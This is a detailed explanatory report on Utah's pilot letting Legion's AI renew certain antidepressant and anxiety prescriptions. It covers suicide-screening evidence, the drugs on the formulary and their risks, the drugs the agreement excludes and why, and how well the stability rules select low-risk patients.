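Research on screening by humans gives some idea of how reliable a patient's denial of suicidal thoughts is. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy, Ryan and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. About 59% of those who died had not expressed such thoughts when researchers or clinicians assessed them.

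Some of the people in that 59% were telling the truth when they were asked. Some of the studies followed people for years, and a person can have no suicidal thoughts one year and develop them the next. The figure therefore covers deaths among both people who concealed suicidal thoughts and people who developed them later. Legion's AI would renew the prescription for either kind of patient on the day of the request, but the remedies differ. Better questions might draw out a patient who is concealing thoughts, while only repeated contact can catch thoughts that begin later.

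Patients' answers still help predict suicide attempts. Simon, Rutter, Peterson and colleagues (2013) followed 84,418 outpatients in *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?* The last of the PHQ-9's nine questions asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. About 4% of patients who answered "nearly every day" attempted suicide within a year, compared with about 0.4% of those who answered "not at all".

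So a yes is a good reason to involve a clinician, but the many patients who answer no still have a small risk. If 30 patients deny such thoughts for every one who has them nearly every day, those who deny them will make about three times as many attempts in total, even though each one's risk is a tenth as high. Legion's patients should be at lower risk than many in these studies, because the pilot excludes anyone with a recent psychiatric hospital stay. But the system knows about a stay only if the patient reports it or a record shows it.

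A patient whom the screening misses loses the chance that a human will notice and offer help. Withholding the drug would not necessarily protect that patient, since losing an antidepressant can also be harmful.

Chatbots add another source of error because they have to interpret what a patient writes. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 of them in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025). They sent each chatbot messages, based on a standard suicide risk scale, that described increasingly serious risk. None met the researchers' original standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 met neither. Common failings were omitting emergency contact details and misunderstanding the context.

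None of these studies tested Legion's system, and the chatbot results may be a poor guide to it. AI models have improved a great deal since the 2025 study. The chatbots in that study also had to manage a conversation with a person in crisis, whereas Legion's AI only has to recognise a danger sign and pass the case on. If it asks a direct question and escalates every yes, it barely has to interpret the reply. Answers such as "I'm fine, just tired of everything" are harder, and a clinician would probably follow them up. Legion has published no figures on how often its AI escalates such answers.

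## Which medicines can it renew?

According to TechRepublic's account of the agreement, Legion's AI may renew 13 drugs. Eleven are antidepressants, and the other two, buspirone and hydroxyzine, treat anxiety. Most of the brand names in the table come from Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, the list for the state's earlier pilot, which includes most of the same drugs. Pharmacies usually dispense generic versions, so a patient's label is more likely to show the name in the first column. The uses listed are FDA-approved unless marked otherwise. The last column gives one or two risks worth asking about at each renewal, though many apply to several of the drugs.

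| Drug | US brand name | Family | Main uses | Chief risks to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | Prozac | SSRI | Depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), panic disorder, bulimia | New medicines, because fluoxetine slows the breakdown of many others |
| Sertraline | Zoloft | SSRI | Depression, OCD, panic disorder, post-traumatic stress | Bleeding, especially with aspirin or ibuprofen |
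| Escitalopram | Lexapro | SSRI | Depression, generalised anxiety | Low sodium, especially in older people |
| Citalopram | Celexa | SSRI | Depression | Disturbed heart rhythm |
| Paroxetine | Paxil | SSRI | Depression, several anxiety disorders | Pregnancy, because of a possible link with heart defects in the baby |
| Venlafaxine XR | Effexor XR | SNRI | Depression, several anxiety disorders | Raised blood pressure |
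| Desvenlafaxine | Pristiq | SNRI | Depression | Raised blood pressure |
| Duloxetine | Cymbalta | SNRI | Depression, generalised anxiety, nerve pain, fibromyalgia | Liver damage, especially in heavy drinkers |
| Bupropion SR and XL | Wellbutrin SR, Wellbutrin XL | Acts on noradrenaline and dopamine | Depression; giving up smoking (SR, as Zyban) | Seizures |
| Trazodone | Desyrel | Blocks some serotonin receptors | Depression; often sleep, without FDA approval | Fainting on standing up; prolonged, painful erections |
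| Mirtazapine | Remeron | Raises release of noradrenaline and serotonin | Depression | Weight gain and daytime sleepiness |
| Buspirone | BuSpar | Acts on one serotonin receptor | Anxiety | Reactions with other drugs that act on serotonin |
| Hydroxyzine | Vistaril, Atarax | Antihistamine | Anxiety, itching | Drowsiness, especially with alcohol or opioids |

### Thirteen drugs or fifteen?

Hart, who also worked from the agreement, puts the number at 15 and names five of the drugs, all of which are in the table. TechRepublic's list has 14 entries if the two forms of bupropion count separately, which is still one short of 15. TechRepublic introduces its list with the word "including", so it may have left a drug out. Or the agreement may count another drug twice, such as hydroxyzine, which comes as two different salts, or paroxetine, which comes in ordinary and controlled-release tablets.

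The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the formularies in its renewal pilots range from "roughly 20 to roughly 200" drugs. Doctronic's list of 190 is clearly at the upper end. Legion's list of 15 only loosely fits the lower end, so either the Office rounded up or the list has grown since April.

Formularies can change after signing. The Office has removed the headache medicine butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from Doctronic's formulary, although Doctronic's web page still shows flecainide. Fifteen is the best figure for Legion's original agreement, because Hart gives it as the limit and TechRepublic gives no total. The Office says each signed agreement contains the full formulary, so a patient whose drug is missing from the table can check the agreement before assuming the AI cannot renew it.

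Eligibility may depend on the form of a drug as well as the drug itself. TechRepublic lists venlafaxine only as XR, the extended-release form, and bupropion only as SR and XL, which also release the drug slowly. According to that list, a patient who takes plain tablets of either drug cannot use the service. A plausible medical reason for excluding plain bupropion tablets is that they raise the level in the blood more sharply, and high levels can cause seizures. None of the accounts mentions a maximum dose for any drug.

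### How the drugs work

Nerve cells signal to each other by releasing chemicals such as serotonin, which they then reabsorb. An SSRI, or selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, blocks the reabsorption of serotonin, so more of it stays in the gap between cells. An SNRI does the same for both serotonin and noradrenaline (called norepinephrine in the US). Noradrenaline also narrows blood vessels, which helps explain why SNRIs can raise blood pressure.

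The other five drugs each work differently. Bupropion blocks the reabsorption of noradrenaline and dopamine and has little effect on serotonin. Mirtazapine blocks receptors that limit the release of noradrenaline and serotonin. It also makes people sleepy and hungry by blocking histamine. Trazodone blocks certain serotonin receptors and, more weakly, the reabsorption of serotonin. Buspirone stimulates one type of serotonin receptor. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that calms people largely by sedating them.

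Researchers understand these effects on nerve cells much better than they understand how the drugs relieve depression. An SSRI starts blocking reabsorption within hours, but patients usually take weeks to feel better. This delay is one reason the pilot excludes people whose dose has recently changed.

### Why these drugs count as lower-risk

None of the 13 medicines is a controlled substance, and most have little potential for abuse. The sertraline label, as DrugCentral reproduces it, describes a study in which sertraline did not produce the "euphoria or drug liking" that researchers saw with alprazolam, a benzodiazepine, and d-amphetamine, a stimulant. Bupropion is a partial exception, because some people crush the tablets and snort or inject them, which can cause seizures. A patient who wanted to misuse bupropion this way would still need an existing prescription.

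Legion's agreement excludes controlled substances, lithium, and any drug that needs new laboratory tests or heart monitoring for safe renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that excluding controlled substances keeps its pilots to drugs "with established safety profiles for routine refill", but controlled status reflects a drug's potential for abuse, and an uncontrolled drug can be very dangerous in other ways. Lithium, for example, is not controlled, yet a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. The additional exclusions therefore make Legion's formulary safer than it would be if the agreement excluded only controlled substances.

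Most patients on the listed drugs do not need routine blood tests, and most take the drugs for months or years. Hydroxyzine and buspirone fit the term "maintenance" less well. According to its label, hydroxyzine has not been systematically studied for anxiety beyond four months, and controlled trials of buspirone lasted only three to four weeks. Many people take hydroxyzine only when they feel anxious. If they request more tablets, their anxiety may be getting worse, so the AI would need to ask how often they have been taking the drug.

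Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on the editorial advisory board of Drug Topics, objects to AI renewal of psychiatric drugs in general, because a sudden event in a patient's life may require a change of treatment. A bereavement, for example, can make last month's dose inadequate even when the drug is safe. Legion's AI cannot adjust the dose, but it could refer such a patient to a clinician if it asked about recent events or the patient reported feeling worse.

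"Lower-risk" therefore makes sense as a comparison with the drugs the agreement excludes, but the listed drugs can still cause serious harm. The warnings on sertraline's label, as reproduced by Medthority, include suicidal thoughts, mania, serotonin syndrome, bleeding, seizures, low sodium, a form of glaucoma and symptoms after stopping the drug.

### Suicidal thoughts and mania

All 11 antidepressants in the table carry a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. According to the FDA's *ZOLOFT (sertraline hydrochloride) tablets, for oral use*, antidepressants increased the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviours in children and young adults. Kaiser Permanente's patient page, *Zoloft 25 mg tablet*, says the concern is greatest for people under 25 and applies the warning to those who take an antidepressant "for any condition", which would include a 22-year-old who takes duloxetine for pain.

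In the placebo-controlled trials cited on antidepressant labels, about 14 more patients per 1,000 under age 18 had suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the drug than on placebo. The difference was about 5 more per 1,000 at ages 18 to 24, about 1 fewer at ages 25 to 64, and about 6 fewer at 65 and over.

Most of these trials were short and followed people who had just started treatment. The labels advise extra care in the first few months and whenever the dose changes, and Legion's stability rule is meant to exclude patients during these periods. A 23-year-old who has taken the same dose of sertraline for two years probably faces much less of this added risk than someone two weeks into treatment. If she stops for a month and restarts without telling anyone, she may be back in the riskier period.

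Legion's questions about suicidal thoughts can identify some patients with this risk, but not those who deny such thoughts or develop them later. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Sertraline*, the risk may be greater in people who have had suicidal thoughts or actions before. Asking about past attempts would therefore help identify patients who need closer attention even if they feel well that day.

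The size of the supply also matters, because some of the listed drugs are more dangerous in overdose than others. An overdose of an SSRI alone is seldom fatal, but a large overdose of bupropion or venlafaxine can cause seizures and life-threatening heart rhythms. A 90-day supply of bupropion XL at 300 mg a day contains 27 grams. No published account gives the largest supply that Legion's AI may authorise. A smaller maximum supply for these two drugs would reduce the danger even when a patient conceals suicidal thoughts.

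Antidepressants can also trigger mania, mostly in people with bipolar disorder. The sertraline label reports mania or hypomania in 0.4% of patients in controlled trials, but those trials generally excluded people known to have bipolar disorder.

Questions about behaviour can detect mania. A person who is becoming hypomanic often feels unusually well and may report that the drug is working better than ever. If the AI asks only about symptoms and effectiveness, it could take that answer as a reason to renew. It would do better to ask how many hours the patient has slept, whether they have spent much more money than usual, and whether friends or relatives have remarked on a change. Even these questions may miss a full manic episode, because people in one often do not recognise that they are ill.

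### Combinations and seizures

Serotonin syndrome is a reaction to too much serotonin activity, usually after a patient combines two drugs that increase it or raises the dose of one. Mild cases cause sweating, tremor, restlessness and diarrhoea. Severe cases cause high fever, rigid muscles and seizures, and can be fatal. Drugs that can cause it when taken with an SSRI or SNRI include the painkiller tramadol, the antibiotic linezolid, some migraine medicines, the herbal remedy St John's wort and monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older class of antidepressants.

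Some risky drug combinations are within Legion's own formulary. Clinicians often prescribe trazodone for sleep to someone on sertraline, or add buspirone to an SSRI, and most patients tolerate these combinations well. The greater danger at renewal is a drug that another clinician has added since the last renewal, or one the patient bought without a prescription. Ibuprofen is a common example. It adds to the bleeding risk of SSRIs and SNRIs, and few people think to mention it.

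Asking what else the patient has taken since the last renewal, including over-the-counter and herbal products, would catch many of these cases. Hart does not mention other medicines when describing the AI's questions. Legion's founders have described a safety review that considers medication, which may include such a check. Doctronic explicitly promises to check each renewal for interactions against the patient's full medication history.

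Pharmacy software provides a second check for interactions between prescription drugs, but it works less well when a patient uses two pharmacies, and it normally has no record of herbal remedies bought in a supermarket. A patient could also use Legion's AI to renew an SSRI and Doctronic's AI to renew a drug that interacts with it, since Doctronic's formulary includes ibuprofen, naproxen and the migraine drug rizatriptan.

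Bupropion's main danger is seizures, and the risk rises with the dose. According to the label for the SR form, about 1 in 1,000 patients have seizures at doses up to 300 mg a day, and about 4 in 1,000 at 400 mg. The FDA advises against any use of bupropion by people who have a seizure disorder, who have ever been diagnosed with anorexia or bulimia, or who are abruptly stopping alcohol, benzodiazepines, barbiturates or anti-seizure drugs.

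A questionnaire could probably reduce this risk more than any other. Patients generally know whether they have had a seizure or an eating disorder, and they can report a recent head injury or a change in their drinking. The original prescriber should have asked about these before starting the drug, but the answers can change. Someone who has taken bupropion safely for three years but stopped drinking heavily last week is now at much higher risk, and may see giving up alcohol as good news unrelated to the refill. A general question about side effects would not reveal the change. The AI should also ask whether the patient takes Zyban, because it contains the same drug as Wellbutrin and a patient taking both would get a double dose.

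### Blood pressure and sodium

High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so asking patients how they feel cannot detect it. Venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, more so at higher doses. In early trials of the plain tablets, sustained high blood pressure developed in about 3% of patients taking less than 100 mg a day and 13% of those taking more than 300 mg, compared with 2% on placebo. Few patients on the XR form take that much, since its recommended maximum for depression is 225 mg, but the label still advises clinicians to check blood pressure before treatment and regularly during it.

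The agreement excludes drugs that need new laboratory work or an electrocardiogram. That exclusion doesn't cover blood pressure readings, which may be why venlafaxine qualified even though it can raise blood pressure and needs regular monitoring. Desvenlafaxine, duloxetine and bupropion can also raise blood pressure.

David Nau, the pharmacy professor, made a similar point about Doctronic, telling Drug Topics that its AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can. Legion's patients must have a visit every six months, but it can take place by video, so a patient on venlafaxine could follow every reported rule for years without anyone measuring their blood pressure. Legion could fix this by asking for a recent blood pressure reading from a home monitor or a pharmacy and escalating if it is high or missing.

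Low sodium is harder to deal with. SSRIs and SNRIs can make the body retain too much water, which dilutes the sodium in the blood. Older people are most at risk, particularly if they also take a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove more salt and water. The early signs are headache, weakness, poor concentration and unsteadiness, which an older patient or a relative may put down to age until the patient falls. Severe cases can lead to seizures or coma.

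Low sodium most often appears in the first weeks of treatment, so the stability rule should exclude many cases. It can still develop later if, for instance, a family doctor starts a diuretic for blood pressure. It is unclear whether Legion treats a new non-psychiatric drug as a recent medication change. The AI could ask about new diuretics, confusion and falls, and escalate if the patient reports any of them. But a confused patient may not answer accurately, and only a blood test can confirm low sodium. No account mentions an upper age limit or an extra check for older patients.

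### When the supply runs out

Refusing or delaying a renewal also carries a risk. People who stop an antidepressant suddenly may have dizziness, nausea, anxiety, irritability, vivid dreams or brief sensations like electric shocks. Their depression or anxiety may also return, though this usually takes longer.

*Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024) provides the best recent estimate of how common these symptoms are, combining 79 studies with about 21,000 patients. About 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant had at least one symptom, and about 3% had severe symptoms. About 17% of people who stopped a placebo also had at least one symptom, which suggests that the drug itself is responsible in roughly one patient in seven. *Incidence and Nature of Antidepressant Discontinuation Symptoms* (Kalfas et al., 2025) also found a modest average effect of about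 one extra symptom in the first week.

These averages may understate withdrawal among Legion's patients. Many of the trials that Kalfas and colleagues reviewed treated people for a few months or less, while Legion's patients may have taken their drug for years. Some researchers argue that withdrawal becomes more common and more severe with longer use, but the evidence comes largely from surveys, and people who had bad withdrawal may be more likely to answer them.

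An older trial more closely resembles a late refill. In *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor discontinuation syndrome* (1998), Rosenbaum and colleagues studied patients who had recovered from depression and were still taking an SSRI, and secretly replaced the drug with a placebo for five to eight days. About 14% of those on fluoxetine developed several new symptoms, compared with 60% on sertraline and 66% on paroxetine. Eli Lilly, which makes fluoxetine, sponsored the trial and had an interest in that result. But the difference makes sense, because fluoxetine and the substance the body turns it into take weeks to clear, while paroxetine is mostly gone within days.

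Venlafaxine clears faster still, and a patient can feel unwell after missing a day or two. Quick renewal therefore matters most for patients on venlafaxine or paroxetine, who are also at the greatest risk if an escalated request waits over a weekend. Legion could reduce that risk by inviting them to apply at least a week before their tablets run out. Nau doubts that an AI service will prevent many lapses, since patients often don't know they have no refills left until the pharmacy tells them.

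Withdrawal could also make the screening answers misleading. A woman who ran out of venlafaxine three days ago may report anxiety, nausea and poor sleep. The AI would have to treat these as worsening symptoms or side effects and send her request to a clinician, which could leave her without the drug for longer. It would need to ask when she took her last dose so it could tell the clinician why she feels ill. If she has missed only a few days, the clinician may renew the prescription straight away.

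## Which medicines are barred, and why?

According to TechRepublic, the agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines, hypnotics (sleeping drugs), antipsychotics, lithium, valproate and clozapine. It also excludes any medication that needs new laboratory work or an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) for safe renewal. The state's fact sheet lists only controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, and Hart adds lithium and drugs that need blood tests. Only TechRepublic lists valproate and clozapine, but both need regular blood tests, so the exclusion for drugs that need laboratory work would cover them anyway.

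The AI may renew only drugs on its formulary, so it could not renew any of these drugs even without a list of exclusions. It also cannot renew many drugs that the exclusions do not mention, such as the mood stabiliser lamotrigine, the non-stimulant ADHD drug atomoxetine and the older antidepressant nortriptyline. Doctronic, Utah's general-purpose AI, does list nortriptyline, so it may renew a psychiatric drug that is off limits to Legion's specialised AI. The exclusions probably matter most if Legion asks to expand its formulary, because it cannot add the excluded drugs without a change to the agreement.

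The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's one general reason for exclusions is that it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. It says no use is excluded forever, but riskier uses need stronger evidence. The Office has not published a reason for each drug, so the reasons below come from the drugs' known risks and federal law.

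Some clinics are more cautious. A standing order published by the UCSF Center for Excellence in Primary Care lets nurses and pharmacists refill many drugs without asking a doctor each time, but it appears to exclude antidepressants as well as antipsychotics.

### Controlled substances

Federal law sorts controlled substances into five schedules, mainly by their potential for abuse and dependence. The common ADHD stimulants, methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine (Adderall), are in Schedule II, the strictest schedule for drugs that doctors may prescribe. Benzodiazepines are in Schedule IV.

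Utah could not have included controlled substances on its own authority. Anyone who prescribes them must register with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, and federal rules require an individual practitioner to issue each prescription for a legitimate medical purpose. A pharmacy may not refill a Schedule II prescription, so a clinician has to write a new one for every supply.

There are also medical reasons to bar stimulants, which raise blood pressure and heart rate and which some patients misuse, share or sell. A clinician who suspects this can check Utah's Controlled Substance Database for other recent prescriptions, but a photo of one pill bottle would not show whether the patient has a second prescriber.

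A drug's legal status does not always reflect even its risk of dependence. The headache medicine that the Office removed from Doctronic's formulary combines butalbital, a barbiturate, with acetaminophen and caffeine. Barbiturates can cause dependence and dangerous withdrawal, but the federal government has long exempted this combination from control, which may be how it got onto a list that excludes controlled substances. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that drugs were removed from the list in response to safety concerns.

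### Benzodiazepines and sleeping drugs

Benzodiazepines such as alprazolam (Xanax) and clonazepam (Klonopin) strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main calming signal. With regular use, the brain adapts and responds less to GABA. If the patient then stops the drug suddenly, the brain becomes overactive, which causes anxiety, sleeplessness and tremor, and sometimes seizures, which can be fatal. Since 2020, the FDA's boxed warning on these drugs has covered abuse, dependence and withdrawal.

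They can also slow breathing. The Carlat Report's *Psychiatric medication considerations in severe medical diseases* notes that this effect grows with the dose, as it does with opioids. Taking them with opioids is especially dangerous.

Stopping a benzodiazepine abruptly can cause seizures, so a patient who wants to stop needs to reduce the dose gradually. The AI may not change doses, which is a reason to keep a clinician involved. But the risk of seizures also means that running out of a benzodiazepine can be more dangerous than running out of any drug on Legion's list, so the exclusion protects these patients only if a human renews their prescriptions on time.

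The most common prescription sleeping drugs, zolpidem, eszopiclone and zaleplon, act on the same receptors as benzodiazepines and are also controlled. MetroPlus (2023), a New York health insurer, warns of delirium, falls, fractures and car crashes among older people who take them. A checklist from San Mateo County Health in California includes whether the clinician has documented why the patient needs a benzodiazepine or one of these three drugs when non-controlled alternatives exist.

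Low-dose doxepin (Silenor) is a hypnotic but not a controlled substance. Doctronic's AI is allowed to renew it, but Legion's is not. Legion's AI can renew trazodone and hydroxyzine, which many people take for sleep, so its exclusion of hypnotics depends on the kind of drug rather than the patient's reason for taking it.

### Antipsychotics and clozapine

Clinicians prescribe antipsychotics for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and sometimes add one to an antidepressant that has not worked well enough. The drugs block dopamine receptors, including in the parts of the brain that control movement, which can cause stiffness, tremor and restlessness. Patients can also develop tardive dyskinesia, usually after months or years of treatment. It causes repeated involuntary movements, often of the face and tongue, that may be permanent.

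Patients do not always notice these movements, so asking patients about them is a poor way to find them. The State of Oregon's *Monitoring Schedule Second Generation Antipsychotic Medications* (2025) suggests tracking them with the Abnormal Involuntary Movement Scale. A clinician using the scale watches the patient and rates movements of the face, limbs and trunk, which a system that relies on written answers cannot do.

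Many newer antipsychotics also increase appetite and disrupt how the body handles sugar and fat. A patient can develop diabetes or high cholesterol without feeling ill. MCCMH's *Minimum Lab Monitoring Psychotropic Medications* (2026), a guide from a public mental health agency in Michigan, recommends testing blood sugar and fats at the start, after three months and then every year. It also recommends weighing patients monthly for the first three months. The annual tests alone would bring antipsychotics under the laboratory exclusion.

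Utah was less strict with Doctronic. Doctronic's formulary has no antipsychotics, but it includes metoclopramide, a nausea drug that blocks dopamine, as antipsychotics do, and carries a boxed warning about tardive dyskinesia.

Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people whom other drugs have not helped. In roughly 1 patient in 100, it causes a severe loss of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and an ordinary infection can then become fatal. Researchers do not fully understand why. The risk is highest in the first months, and a patient may feel well until an infection starts, so only a blood count can detect the loss early. Slides from Optum Health Education give the long-standing schedule as weekly counts for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. The slides also include a warning about inflammation of the heart muscle, which has killed some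 patients.

Until February 2025, a federal safety programme required prescribers to report blood counts before pharmacies could dispense clozapine. The FDA stopped enforcing the programme that month and formally ended it in June because it had made the drug hard to obtain, but the agency continued to recommend the blood counts. A missing result no longer automatically stops a pharmacy from dispensing the drug, so the clinician who renews the prescription now has more responsibility for checking the counts.

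### Lithium and valproate

Lithium can become unsafe even when the dose has not changed, whereas for most drugs on Legion's list an unchanged dose is a fair sign that the treatment is still safe. The usual target blood level for long-term treatment is roughly 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre, and poisoning becomes likely above about 1.5. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so a patient who is dehydrated or short of salt retains more lithium. Ibuprofen and several blood pressure drugs also raise the level. A patient who has taken the same dose for ten years can therefore develop lithium poisoning after a week of vomiting or after starting lisinopril.

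Early lithium poisoning causes a coarse tremor, diarrhoea and unsteadiness. Severe poisoning can cause seizures and permanent brain damage. An AI could ask about symptoms, but it would need a blood test to know the lithium level. Lithium can also damage the kidneys and slow the thyroid over the years, and San Mateo County Health's checklist includes a test for each. The Carlat Report adds that lithium can slow the heart's natural pacemaker and advises ECG monitoring for patients who already have a conduction problem.

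Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder. About 1 in 10 babies exposed to it in the womb has a major malformation. Spina bifida and related defects affect 1 or 2 in 100 exposed babies, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 babies generally. At age six, children exposed to valproate in the womb also scored 8 to 11 points lower on IQ tests than children exposed to other epilepsy drugs. Valproate interferes with folate and with the way an embryo switches genes on and off, though researchers have not settled how much each contributes to the harm.

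Legion's AI asks about pregnancy, but the question would often come too late for a patient taking valproate. The tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes about four weeks after conception, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. A clinician has to discuss contraception and alternatives well before then. Valproate can also cause liver failure and a low platelet count, so the exclusion also makes sense for men and older women.

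### Citalopram, hydroxyzine and the ECG rule

The last exclusion is harder to apply because some drugs call for an ECG only in some patients. The QT interval on an ECG is the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and then recharge electrically for the next beat. Citalopram lengthens it by slowing the flow of potassium out of heart cells. If the interval becomes too long, a stray electrical signal can set off a fast, irregular rhythm called torsades de pointes, which can cause fainting or sudden death.

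The effect grows with the dose. In the study behind the FDA's warning, citalopram lengthened the QT interval by an average of 8.5 milliseconds at 20 mg a day and 18.5 at 60 mg. Normal intervals are mostly below 450 milliseconds, and doctors worry most about those above 500, so citalopram alone would push few healthy people past 500. In 2011 the FDA advised against doses above 40 mg, and in 2012 it set a lower limit for several groups. For two of those groups, the concern is CYP2C19, a liver enzyme that breaks down citalopram.

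| Patient | FDA's maximum daily dose | How Legion could check |
|---|---|---|
| Adult aged 60 or under with none of the factors below | 40 mg | Dose on the pharmacy label |
| Over 60 | 20 mg | Date of birth on the ID |
| Liver disease that slows the drug's breakdown | 20 mg | Patient's answer or medical record |
| Takes cimetidine or another drug that blocks CYP2C19 | 20 mg | Patient's answer; pharmacy records miss drugs bought without a prescription |
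| Inherited a slow form of CYP2C19 | 20 mg | Genetic test, which few patients have had |

A patient can cross one of these limits just by getting older. A man who has done well on 40 mg for years is within the limit at 60, but at 61 his dose is twice the limit. The AI cannot lower his dose, so the safe response is to refer him to a clinician. Simple software could do that by comparing his date of birth with the age limit on the label. A patient could also cross a limit by starting omeprazole, a heartburn drug sold in supermarkets that blocks CYP2C19. Some psychiatrists consider the FDA's limits too strict, and a clinician may decide to keep a patient above them, but the AI is not supposed to make that judgment.

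Citalopram's label advises against the drug for people who were born with a long QT interval, who have a slow heartbeat, low potassium or magnesium, a recent heart attack or uncontrolled heart failure, or who take other drugs that lengthen the interval. If a clinician decides that such a patient needs citalopram anyway, the label recommends ECG monitoring, which it does not advise for everyone. It also recommends periodic blood tests for patients prone to low potassium or magnesium, which can include those on diuretics.

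Hydroxyzine's label says that people with a long QT interval must not take it, and that people who have heart disease or take other drugs that lengthen the QT interval should use it with caution. In 2015, European regulators capped the adult dose at 100 mg a day, while the American label allows up to 400 mg a day for anxiety.

TechRepublic's wording, "medications that require new lab work or ECG monitoring for safe renewal", can be read two ways. It could bar only drugs that require monitoring in every patient, which would leave citalopram and hydroxyzine available to everyone who meets the other conditions. Or it could bar any drug that requires monitoring for the particular patient's renewal, so that a patient with heart failure could not renew citalopram through the pilot but a healthy 30-year-old could. The second reading protects patients better and fits the words "for safe renewal".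 To apply it, the AI would have to ask about heart disease, fainting and other medicines, and Hart's account of its questions mentions none of these.

A patient may take citalopram for depression and hydroxyzine for anxiety, both of which are on Legion's list. Both can lengthen the QT interval, and citalopram's label recommends an ECG for patients who take it with another drug that does so. A system that checks each prescription separately could miss the combination and renew both.

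### Patients who take a permitted and a barred drug

Many people take a permitted antidepressant alongside a barred drug, such as sertraline with a stimulant, or venlafaxine with an antipsychotic. TechRepublic lists medicines that the agreement excludes, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what the AI may not prescribe, but neither they nor Hart reports that taking a barred drug disqualifies a patient. By these accounts, a woman who takes escitalopram and lithium could have the AI renew the escitalopram while her psychiatrist handles the lithium. The agreement may contain a condition on other medicines that these accounts omit.

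A reasonable argument for allowing this is that she already sees a clinician for blood tests because she takes lithium, so she may be better supervised than someone who takes escitalopram alone. But adding lithium to escitalopram increases the risk of serotonin syndrome, and an antipsychotic such as ziprasidone lengthens the QT interval, which makes it dangerous to combine with citalopram.

Splitting the renewals creates another problem when only one drug runs out. Suppose the woman misses her blood test and her psychiatrist won't renew the lithium until she has the test. If the AI renews her escitalopram in the meantime, she is taking an antidepressant without the drug that protects her from mania. Or suppose a man takes bupropion and alprazolam, and his alprazolam refill is late. The AI could still renew his bupropion, even though stopping alprazolam abruptly adds to bupropion's seizure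 risk.

It is uncertain whether Legion's system would detect the second drug. ChatAI's *AI-Powered Prescription Refills Roll Out for Mental Health Care* (2026) reports that the screening checks for drug interactions, but it wrongly says the service began rolling out in April, so it is weak evidence. Legion's clinicians could find stimulants and benzodiazepines in Utah's Controlled Substance Database, but not lithium, valproate or antipsychotics, which are not controlled.

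The AI could also ask whether any other psychiatric drug has changed, run out or been stopped, because a question about newly added medicines would miss an old one that has lapsed. If it escalated every case where the patient said yes, along with combinations known to be dangerous, patients on other stable combinations could still use the service.

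## How well do the stability rules pick out low-risk patients?

The rule against psychiatric hospital stays in the past year excludes patients during the months after discharge when suicide is most common. But their risk remains much higher than other people's for years after they become eligible. The rule requiring unchanged doses is a weaker guide to who will stay well. In a trial of four drugs on Legion's list, 39% of the people assigned to stay on the same antidepressant and dose relapsed within a year.

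These findings come from patients outside the pilot. The pilot had not started when Constantin reported on it in December 2026, so nobody yet knows how often Legion's own patients relapse or come to harm.

### Suicide after a psychiatric hospital stay

Matthew Large, a professor at UNSW in Australia, led a meta-analysis of 100 studies of people discharged from psychiatric hospitals. The average rate was 484 suicides per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), about 44 times the global suicide rate in 2012.

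The rate falls steeply at first, then slowly. The first two figures in the table come from a meta-analysis cited in *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Large's meta-analysis.

| Period covered | Suicides per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| First week after discharge | About 2,950 |
| First month | About 2,060 |
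| First three months | 1,132 |
| Studies lasting 3 months to 1 year | 654 |
| Studies lasting 1 to 5 years | 494 |
| Studies lasting 5 to 10 years | 366 |
| Studies lasting more than 10 years | 277 |

The last four figures are averages over each study's whole follow-up, which usually includes the high-risk first weeks, so they overstate the risk at the end of the period. If the rate averages 654 over the first year and 1,132 over the first three months, it averages about 495 over the other nine, less than half the early rate. The figures show a gradual decline, with no clear break at twelve months to suggest a cut-off there.

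If the same group of patients had a suicide rate of 654 in the first year and averaged 366 over five to ten years, roughly 18% to 36% of their suicides would occur in the first year. Most would occur later, when the hospital rule no longer applied, although another admission would have excluded some of these patients again.

*Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 narrative review, suggests that the high suicide risk after discharge reflects how ill these patients are and is not caused by the hospital stay alone. Someone with recurrent severe depression is still prone to episodes a year after discharge.

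The averages probably overstate the risk among former inpatients whom Legion would accept, because they include many people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who often need drugs that the AI may not renew. Someone who left hospital three years ago, now takes only escitalopram and passes every other check is likely to be at lower risk than the averages in the table. Risk also depends on the reason for admission. In Large's meta-analysis, the rate among people admitted with suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 2,078, more than four times the average. Legion could therefore learn more by asking why a patient was admitted, even if it was years ago, than by asking only when.

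Because the rule covers only psychiatric stays, it may let through another group at high risk. *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings*, by Wang, Swaraj and colleagues, combined 115 studies of people who went to an emergency department or an ordinary hospital ward with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Their suicide rate after discharge was 483 per 100,000 person-years, almost the same as the average after a psychiatric stay. Many of them would have no psychiatric stay to report. Legion could close much of this gap by asking about any hospital or emergency visit for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

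### Most suicides follow no recent admission

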